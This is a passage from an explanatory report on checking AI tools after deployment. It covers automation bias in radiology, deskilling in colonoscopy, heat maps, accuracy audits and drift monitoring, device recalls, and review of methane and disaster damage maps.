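A response to an alert also doesn't necessarily mean that the leak has been repaired. According to New Energy World, responding requires a country or company to investigate the cause and share its findings, including whether the operator has taken any action. It adds that low response rates sometimes reflect technical barriers rather than indifference. By November 2026, the UN had confirmed action to reduce emissions at 46 major sources in 13 countries (Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026)),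 after issuing more than 5,000 alerts (Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026)). Comparing these two figures somewhat overstates the lack of action, because one source can set off many alerts.

As with the chest X-rays in LungIMPACT, better detection would do little to shorten the delay that follows. Finding 10% more leaks would produce at most about 10% more responses, while raising the response rate from 13% to 26% would double them. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* proposes that governments name an official for each alert, who contacts the operator within one to three days. The operator would then have 10 to 30 days to find the source and fix it or plan a repair. The whole process should take 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 for the least urgent.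 The agency also wants these officials to have clear legal power to demand an answer. Once an operator reports a repair, the UN team can check new satellite images to see whether the plume has gone.

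## How people check the output

At least three analysts check each methane plume before the UN sends an alert. In hospitals and relief agencies, the checker is often one busy person who can already see the system's answer. That person is a safeguard only if they catch a good share of the system's mistakes.

Suppose an AI tool finds 80 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist reading without it would find 14 of the 20 it misses. If the radiologist still finds those 14 when using the tool and accepts every correct flag, together they miss 6 cancers. But if the radiologist relies on the tool and finds only 8 of the 20, they miss 12. A 2026 experiment measured a drop of about this size.

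### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even over contrary evidence. It can lead a person to accept a wrong flag or miss something the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the best-known experiment on how radiologists check AI output. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

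| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have helped. A tool that was wrong 30% of the time would also be unusually inaccurate.

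In a 2026 experiment in Milan, researchers altered the output of a real AI system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category to create plausible errors. When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it after giving their own answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 61 of 180 (34%). Half the mammograms showed cancer, and the error rate was again unrealistically high, so the figures don't predict how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

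Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the tool, then read them again with it six weeks later. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 10 of these 14 cancers (71%) without the tool and 5 or 6 (39%) with it.

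Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points when they read these cases with AI (0.44 per second, down from 0.47). That change seems too small to explain the whole drop. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Both results could partly reflect readers calling back fewer women in the second round, regardless of what the tool marked.

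AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers suggest suppliers set thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Experienced readers may be able to do this, but inexperienced readers have more trouble. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in the brain. On scans with false AI alarms, inexperienced readers called 23% unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without AI.

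Live use is harder to interpret because nobody knows which suggestions are wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one US health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The rejection rate alone doesn't show which, because if 12% of the findings were false, a radiologist would have the same rate by rejecting exactly those or by rejecting 12% at random.

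### Doctor and AI compared with either alone

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

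A radiologist using an AI tool can be more accurate than one working alone but less accurate than the tool. Suppose the tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 90 of 100 scans, and the radiologist alone gets 80 right. If the radiologist uses the tool but overrules it on ten scans, correcting three errors and introducing seven, the final score is 86. Overruling improves on the tool's score only if the radiologist is right in more than half of those cases.

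Medical studies have produced both patterns:

| Task and measure | Radiologists alone | AI alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour scans (balanced accuracy) | 69.8% | 82.4% | 74.3% |
| Mammogram categories, senior radiologists (average F1) | 51.1% | 52.9% | 55.0% |
| Mammogram categories, mid-level radiologists (average F1) | 46.1% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

The first row comes from *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), which also tested the reverse arrangement, where the AI received the radiologists' opinions and gave the final answer. The AI then scored 84.1%, the best result of all. The other rows come from *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), which had only six radiologists in total, so the differences between those rows may be due to chance.

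In the largest of these experiments, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by AUC, but that using it did not improve their performance on average. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data with a simpler measure, agreement with a panel of five experts on whether each finding was present. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, or about one extra correct judgement in 190.

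The original researchers blame "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. These findings are compatible with the evidence of automation bias, because a reader can trust a tool too little on average and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong. The difficulty for radiologists is knowing when to defer to the AI. Martin found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI, though the association was weaker in some alternative analyses.

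Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, proposes dividing the cases instead. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's assessment only when they are unsure. This resembles the Dutch screening simulation described earlier, and it depends on the AI's confidence being reliable at the hospital using it.

A hospital has reasons to keep a radiologist involved even when the AI scores higher on a test. The radiologist may know about a patient's symptoms or notice that a new scanner has changed the images. The hospital should design the review around what the radiologist can add. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from teamwork, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

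### Do doctors lose their skills?

Automation bias affects decisions made with AI. Regular use of AI might also make doctors perform worse when they work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. Because the study was observational, something else may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Doctors may therefore have been more tired or rushed. The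 study didn't measure other changes in how the clinics worked. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor whose tool looks for growths may spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall, which is harmful only if the tool fails and nobody can do its job. In a reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that if AI does weaken unaided performance, randomised trials could exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have become worse without it.

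A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
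| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors also gained practice over roughly two years, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

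The two studies also differed in when researchers measured the doctors' work without AI. The Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect may therefore be a temporary habit, though it would still matter if the software failed.

The evidence from radiology is mostly anecdotal so far. A London hospital withdrew its chest X-ray tool in 2025 when the funding ran out, and some trainees found that they could no longer report confidently without it (AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026)). Trainees can lose confidence without becoming less accurate, so a hospital could check their accuracy by having them regularly report a set of scans with the tool switched off.

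### Heat maps

Many imaging tools colour the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most to the result. A common method, Grad-CAM, works like this:

1. A late layer of the network produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where the network detected a particular pattern.
2. The software calculates how much the score for, say, "cancer" would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. The average change is that grid's weight.
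3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero.
4. It stretches the combined grid over the scan and colours the high values.

For a standard network with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid may be only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A map can therefore show roughly where a pattern was but not what it was. A bright patch over a lung could be due to a tumour or a chest drain.

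Researchers test saliency maps in several ways. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change the map completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that maps from some methods hardly changed, although Grad-CAM's maps did change. Other tests check whether the map overlaps with the area an expert outlined, and whether two networks trained in the same way produce similar maps. Arun and colleagues (2021) ran tests of these kinds on eight methods using chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one.

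The Milan experiment is the best evidence that heat maps can still help reviewers. When wrong advice was shown first, radiologists followed it in 18% of readings with a heat map, compared with 36% without one. The rate also halved when the advice was shown second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the radiologists apparently used the maps in their last session. The researchers had also altered the suggestions artificially. If the maps came from the unaltered model, they may have conflicted with the false suggestions and exposed them. When a real model makes a mistake, its map comes from the same faulty calculation and may look consistent with the mistake.

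In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, who led the experiment, warns that a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing and advises treating the map as a prompt to look again. A map is also of little use when the tool misses a cancer, because there may be no highlighted area to question.

### Designing a check that works

Pesapane's first advice to trainees is to read the scan before opening the AI output. In the Milan experiment, though, this barely reduced the harm from wrong suggestions (34% compared with 36%). The main advantage of reading the scan first may be the record it creates. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends saving the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. If biopsies and follow-up later show that AI led radiologists to correct 30 errors and abandon 12 right answers,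 the department can study those 12 cases. Without the first decisions, it would see only a net gain of 18 right answers.

A second reader is another safeguard. MASAI reserved double reading for the mammograms with the highest AI scores, which helps when one radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag but not when the AI gives a cancer a low score. A hospital could also send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second reader. That reader should not see the AI result, to reduce the risk that human and AI "drift together", which a researcher in AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing* warns is the worst case.

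Training for radiologists can include simulated cases with wrong outputs, so that they experience the tool's typical failures. They see few examples in ordinary work, because cancers are rare in screening and they may not learn about a missed one until much later.

There is little evidence that such training works. Perkins (2026), in *Ethical AI in Radiology*, reports a study in which experts who received detailed feedback on their own performance and the AI's did not use its advice much better afterwards. Basic expertise may matter more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, but hardly affected residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. This is a reason to teach trainees to read images without AI first.

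A hospital can test whether reviewers catch errors in daily work by adding old scans with known diagnoses and wrong AI outputs to the normal reading list. Radiologists are told that a case was a test once they have finished it. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem in a department, but not to rank individual radiologists. The software must keep the test reports out of real patients' records, and staff should know that the programme exists.

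Someone also needs the power to act when a reviewer finds a fault. At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, told hospitals to settle "Who has the authority?" before introducing a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions: overriding a single output, suspending the tool across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal review provides, since a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray doesn't tell the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors.

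Any radiologist could override a result from the head-CT tool, and the senior radiologist on duty could suspend the tool at any hour. Restarting it can wait until a safety lead has seen the fault explained and the tests repeated. Suspending the tool should be the easier decision, because the department can go back to reading scans in its usual order. A drill would show whether the night staff know whom to call and how to switch the tool off.

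### Checking damage maps

Analysts usually review a damage map before release. With HASTE, the reviewer is often the person who labelled the training data, and may approve a map that repeats their own labelling mistakes. A better check would be for a second analyst to label a sample of buildings without seeing the model's predictions.

After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that organises volunteer mapping, combined damage predictions from up to three AI sources. It asked volunteers to check the predictions in MapSwipe, an app that splits a mapping job into small visual tasks. The volunteers judged whether they could see damage and could answer "uncertain". About 600 people took part in four days, according to the team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*.

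Voting works well when volunteers make unrelated mistakes. If each of five people is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if the damage is hard to see and each person has a 20% chance of recognising it, the majority is right only 6% of the time. The charity acknowledges that many people can be wrong together and that conflicting votes are hard to resolve. An agency could pass buildings with conflicting votes to an experienced analyst and publish the vote counts so that users can see which results are doubtful.

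The choice of buildings matters as much as the number of volunteers. If volunteers check only the buildings that the AI flagged, they can remove false alarms but can't find missed damage, so they also need to check some unflagged buildings. The app should hide the AI's answer from them. Adding a few buildings with known damage would test the volunteers' accuracy.

Even a perfect reviewer can judge only what the image shows. Images taken from directly above don't show cracked columns, fallen interior walls, damaged foundations or ground floors crushed beneath intact roofs. Trees, smoke, shadows and neighbouring towers hide other damage. More reviewers voting on the same images would probably not have found the four damaged dialysis centres that Microsoft's map missed in Türkiye.

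Images taken at an angle show some of the walls, and drones or people in the street can show more. The charity says remote checking is incomplete until someone combines it with field data. Until then, a map should label these buildings "no damage visible from above" rather than "undamaged", so nobody takes the label as permission to go back inside.

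## Monitoring, updates and incidents after release

Radiologists who check scans one at a time can easily miss a drop in a tool's accuracy. Hospitals therefore need post-deployment monitoring, which means repeatedly checking that the tool still works as expected.

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full live use. The radiologists who did monitor a tool usually compared its results with the radiology reports by hand.

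### The Royal College's four steps

The Royal College of Radiologists published a monitoring procedure for British hospitals in March 2026. The hospital first names a person to run the monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director. It then follows four steps:

1. List the AI products in use. British law has required this since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. Each entry gives the company, the product, the current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and that version. The college suggests listing other AI devices too.
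2. Decide what to monitor. The college uses three headings: people (does everyone use the tool as intended?), process (does it receive every relevant scan and return results promptly?) and product (are its findings accurate?).
3. Collect data. Pathology results or the patient's final outcome are the best reference, but a radiologist's report or a follow-up scan may have to do. The hospital also tracks how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, compares results between scanners, and watches for changes in the patients it receives.
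4. Act on problems. The hospital reports incidents, asks the supplier to explain any change in performance, and shares its findings with other hospitals. If the results get worse, it may check more cases or suspend the tool.

The law requires a record of only the year of the current version, which is too vague for monitoring. To explain a sudden change, a hospital needs the exact date of each AI update and scanner upgrade.

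Process failures can affect more patients than inaccurate results do. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes one at a screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. Images from 4,992 women, 29% of those in the study, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. An audit of the AI's accuracy would have missed this problem because these women had no AI results to check.

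Simple counts can reveal such failures. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe monitoring at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email showed that the count for one MRI tool had fallen to zero. Someone had changed the text description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer sent them to the tool. In another case, the number of times staff accepted or rejected results rose sharply because a new user was responding to output from the wrong tool. Hospitals can compile these counts without knowing the correct diagnosis, so they are a good place to start.

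### A pneumothorax audit with numbers

To measure accuracy, a hospital has to compare the AI's findings with something else. The college gives an example for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The hospital starts in shadow mode and uses software to search the radiologists' reports for the word, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Suppose the results for 2,000 X-rays are:

| | Report: pneumothorax | Report: none | Total |
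|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| No AI flag | 12 | 1,902 | 1,914 |
| Total | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

The AI's result differs from the report for 60 X-rays, or 3%. The AI has a sensitivity of 76% (38 of 50) and a positive predictive value of 44% (38 of 86) when scored against the reports.

Expert radiologists then review the 60 disagreements. Suppose they find that 8 of the AI's 48 extra flags were correct and that the reports were right about all 12 cases the AI missed. There are now 58 confirmed cases. The AI's sensitivity rises to 79% (46 of 58) and its positive predictive value to 53% (46 of 86). The college also calculates the enhanced detection rate, the share of confirmed cases that the AI flagged and the original report missed:

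EDR = 8 / 58 ≈ 14%.

The real benefit would probably be smaller, since radiologists reject some correct flags. They would also have to look at 40 false alarms to find the 8 extra cases.

Because the experts review only disagreements, a pneumothorax that both the AI and the report missed counts as a true negative. If the 1,902 X-rays in the last cell included six of these, the AI's sensitivity would be 72% instead of 79%. Checking a random sample from that cell helps only a little. A sample of 200 has about an even chance of containing none of the six, and finding none would also be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 28 missed cases in the cell. Looking at later CT scans and return visits would probably uncover more missed cases for the same effort.

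Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies told Hall about a way to run such audits at scale. A language model compares the AI's output with the reports, and radiologists review samples of both agreements and disagreements. If the AI clears X-rays without a radiologist, there is no report to compare with its output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays the system classifies as normal.

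The college recommends repeating the pneumothorax audit once the tool is live. But by then radiologists have usually seen the AI's result before they finish the report, so disagreement can fall simply because they follow it. Blinded second readings of a random sample would keep the comparison independent.

### How many cases an alarm needs

The college suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits could prompt a review, but it leaves the sample size to the hospital. To compare two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each audit is roughly

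*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 3% to 8%,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.1027 / 0.0025 ≈ 320.

With only 100 cases per audit, the hospital would detect a real rise of this size about a third of the time. Even if the true rate stayed at 5.5%, the count would go up by five or more between two audits about 8% of the time by chance. A hospital that audited ten such tools every quarter would see about three of these chance rises a year.

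Changes in sensitivity take longer to detect because only patients with the disease count towards it. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, each audit needs nearly 200 confirmed cases, which means about 6,800 X-rays at the rate in the invented audit. Changes are even harder to detect in cancer screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes drift as difficult to detect in a screening population because results varied so much from week to week in the London trial run of Google's mammography system, described earlier.

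A hospital can get an earlier warning by updating a running total after each case, called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, instead of waiting for the next audit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions research that applied CUSUM charts to medical AI. To detect a rise in disagreements between the AI and radiologists from 3% to 8% of cases, the chart adds 0.98 for each disagreement, the logarithm of 0.08/0.03, and subtracts 0.053 for each agreement, the logarithm of 0.97/0.92. The total never goes below zero. At the normal rate of 3%, there are about 32 agreements for each disagreement, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 8%, there are only 11 or 12, so it climbs. With an alarm set at 5, the chart would detect the rise after about 150 cases on average and raise a false alarm about once in 9,000 cases. The hospital has to measure its normal rate first, and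 the chart can't detect errors that the AI and the radiologists share.

### When an upgrade changes the results

Performance can also change suddenly. In the college's main example, a breast screening service installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography machines. The AI stayed the same, but its recall rate tripled, and the college says it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, which raised the AI's scores. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the recall rate back down while keeping sensitivity high.

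The college's account combines two results from the original study, which ran the AI on stored mammograms from Aberdeen and so affected no patients. With the supplier's default threshold, the AI would have recalled 48% of women over the whole period. With a threshold chosen for the site, it would have recalled 8–13% a month before the upgrade and 24–39% afterwards. The threefold rise was real, but it does not explain the 48% figure.

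The researchers then set separate thresholds of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. These thresholds reduced the overall recall rate to 13%, and the AI would still have found 277 of 303 cancers detected at screening. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of women and found 261 of the cancers. The upgrade did not make the human readers less accurate, so they might not have suspected that it could affect the AI.

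Finding a new threshold can take a while because the hospital needs confirmed cancers imaged with the new software. In Aberdeen there were so few at first that the researchers had to supply 35 more. In the meantime, a hospital could choose the threshold that restores the old recall rate, which can be done without confirmed diagnoses. That would protect staff from a large number of false alarms, but the hospital would still have to check how many cancers the AI was missing.

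Replacing a machine can have a similar effect. In British test data, Google's system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one model of mammography machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

Updates to the AI also need checking, including those that a change control plan lets the supplier release without a new review. The college describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT, where staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size changed enough to alter the follow-up. A nodule may therefore seem to have grown since the last scan only because a different version measured it. The comparison does not show which version was right.

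*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the system used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave a high-risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That is encouraging, but before switching, a hospital would also need to know how many healthy women each version gave a high-risk score.

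A hospital can prepare for updates by keeping a fixed set of local scans with known diagnoses and running every new version on them. Because both versions analyse the same scans, the hospital only needs to compare the cases where their results differ. If the new version misses 12 cancers that the old one found but finds 10 that the old one missed, there is no clear difference, whereas if it finds only 2, the hospital has good reason to delay the update. After a scanner upgrade, the hospital also needs new images, since old scans can't show how the upgrade changes the pictures.

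### Drift checks without diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses can take months, so researchers have developed checks that use only the images or the AI's output. A common version works like this:

1. Take 200 images from a period when the system worked well and 200 recent ones.
2. Turn each image into a list of numbers. These may be the AI's output probabilities or the internal features from which it calculates them.
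3. Measure how far apart the two groups are, for example by the distance between their averages.
4. Shuffle all 400 images into two random groups 999 times and measure the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, raise an alarm.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested data drift checks on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). A check that combined the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, while the model's average AUC across 14 findings hardly changed. A stable average is only partly reassuring, because performance on individual findings can change much more than the average.

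These checks also need a lot of data. When the researchers increased the share of men among the patients, the combined check detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but none of the increases with 500. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

A monitoring alarm doesn't necessarily mean that patients are at risk. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models without changing any output, so the changes could not have affected any diagnosis. A check on the features still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a check on the outputs raised none.

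The researchers also made 30 changes to the images themselves, such as blurring or brightening them. The feature check detected 97% of these and the output check 52%. Output-based measures better predicted how much less accurate the models' probabilities became, but a feature-based measure better predicted a fall in AUC. The changes were artificial and the models fairly weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same detection rates.

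A more basic problem is that output checks can miss a drop in accuracy. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 mammograms, finds 80 of the 100 cancers and raises 420 false alarms. A year later, it reads another 10,000, finds 60 of 100 cancers and raises 440 false alarms. It flagged 5% of mammograms both times, so a check on the flag rate shows no change, although missed cancers have doubled from 20 to 40.

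Hospitals should treat a drift alarm as a reason to collect diagnoses and measure accuracy, rather than proof of a fault. Brady and colleagues suggest recording the characteristics of the images when a hospital accepts a system, and re-evaluating the system if those characteristics change. If performance has fallen, the hospital also has to find the cause. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that most correction methods apply a preset remedy without examining why performance fell. If the cause is a broken detector in one scanner, for example, retraining the AI would be a poor response.

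### What recalls can tell us

Faults that affect many hospitals may lead to a recall, which in the United States can mean either correcting a product or removing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Each event is one recall number for one device, so a fault shared by several products can count several times.

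Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as the audit of public records described earlier. Companies had recalled 43 of them:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
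|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not clear from the records | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rates differ by a factor of about three. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with unclear records had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The link is therefore uncertain, though Ren and colleagues present it as one of their main findings.

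Even a firm link would not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the type of product could affect both whether a study is done and whether the product is recalled. For example, a company may see no need for a clinical study of a scanner with built-in AI that sharpens images, and may later recall the scanner because of an electrical fault. In the same data, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. These companies may rush products to market, as the researchers suggest, but their products may also be more widely used, so more people could find faults.

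There are good reasons to require clinical studies anyway, since they show how well a product works. The recall data add only modest support.

A low recall rate doesn't show that faults are rare either. A fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it, connects it with the AI and reports it, and the company acts. Suppose a fault causes 100 extra missed cancers across 50 hospitals, two in each. If staff link one in ten of these to the AI and report half of those, there will be five reports nationwide. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a company could have fixed a serious fault without appearing in the count.

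### Reporting and sharing incidents

British hospitals can report incidents through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme as well as their own systems. The college's definition covers events that caused or nearly caused an injury, and those that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so it would include the child's delayed head CT described earlier.

A useful incident report includes the AI version, the scanner and its software version, the AI's output, what the radiologist wrote and what happened to the patient. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether ten missed fractures at ten hospitals have a common cause.

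*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers voluntary reports probably insufficient on their own because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. Different sources can also cover different problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found at least one problem report for 77 of the 903 devices, but only 16 devices appeared in both sources. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither.

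Shared registries can help hospitals combine their evidence about AI tools. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a register of which British hospitals use which AI tools, and encourages departments to add the ones they use. A hospital that finds a fault can use the register to contact others with the same product.

Hospitals could also pool their monitoring data. Four hospitals with 80 cases each would together have the 320 needed to detect the rise in disagreement described above. But if one hospital in ten had upgraded its scanners and its disagreement rate rose from 3% to 8%, the pooled rate would rise only to 3.5%. A shared registry should therefore record versions and report results separately for each group of hospitals with the same equipment.

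The United States is starting to build something similar. In November 2026, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker said the organisation had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. ECRI has also expanded its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

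### Keeping satellite systems up to date

Gradual drift is less of a problem for HASTE, which uses a new model for each disaster, than for a hospital tool. Systems that run the same model for months face a risk closer to the one in Aberdeen. For instance, if an image supplier changed its colour correction, a ready-made damage model might start to flag intact roofs. Before using the new images, the agency could ask the supplier to process a few old scenes with both the old and new corrections, and compare the results.

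The UN's methane system is easier to monitor than most hospital tools because analysts check every detection. The share they confirm is a running measure of precision, which was 12% in the test described earlier. By the formula above, they would need about 350 detections before a change and 350 after it to notice a fall to 6%. At the test's rate, that is about 40 scenes, and the system processes around 75 a day. It would take somewhat longer in practice because detections in the same scene are not independent. An increase in missed leaks would be harder to notice, but analysts could check whether the system still flags sites known to leak continuously.

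Building footprints go out of date even if the model and the images stay the same. Suppose a town had 10,000 buildings when volunteers mapped it and has grown by 5% a year since. After four years it has about 12,200 buildings, and the footprints cover 82% of them. A model that finds 90% of the damaged buildings that have footprints would then find only about 74% of all damaged buildings, if new and old buildings are equally likely to be damaged. An agency can check coverage before a disaster by picking random buildings on a recent image and counting how many have a footprint. It can then update the footprints in the fastest-growing districts first.

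A relief agency usually has no device regulator to report to, so it should at least provide an address where its map users can send error reports. If a team finds a collapsed clinic where the map shows no damage, the agency should record the map version, the image date, the source of the building footprint and any decision the error affected. If an old footprint file caused the error, the agency can warn others who use the same file.
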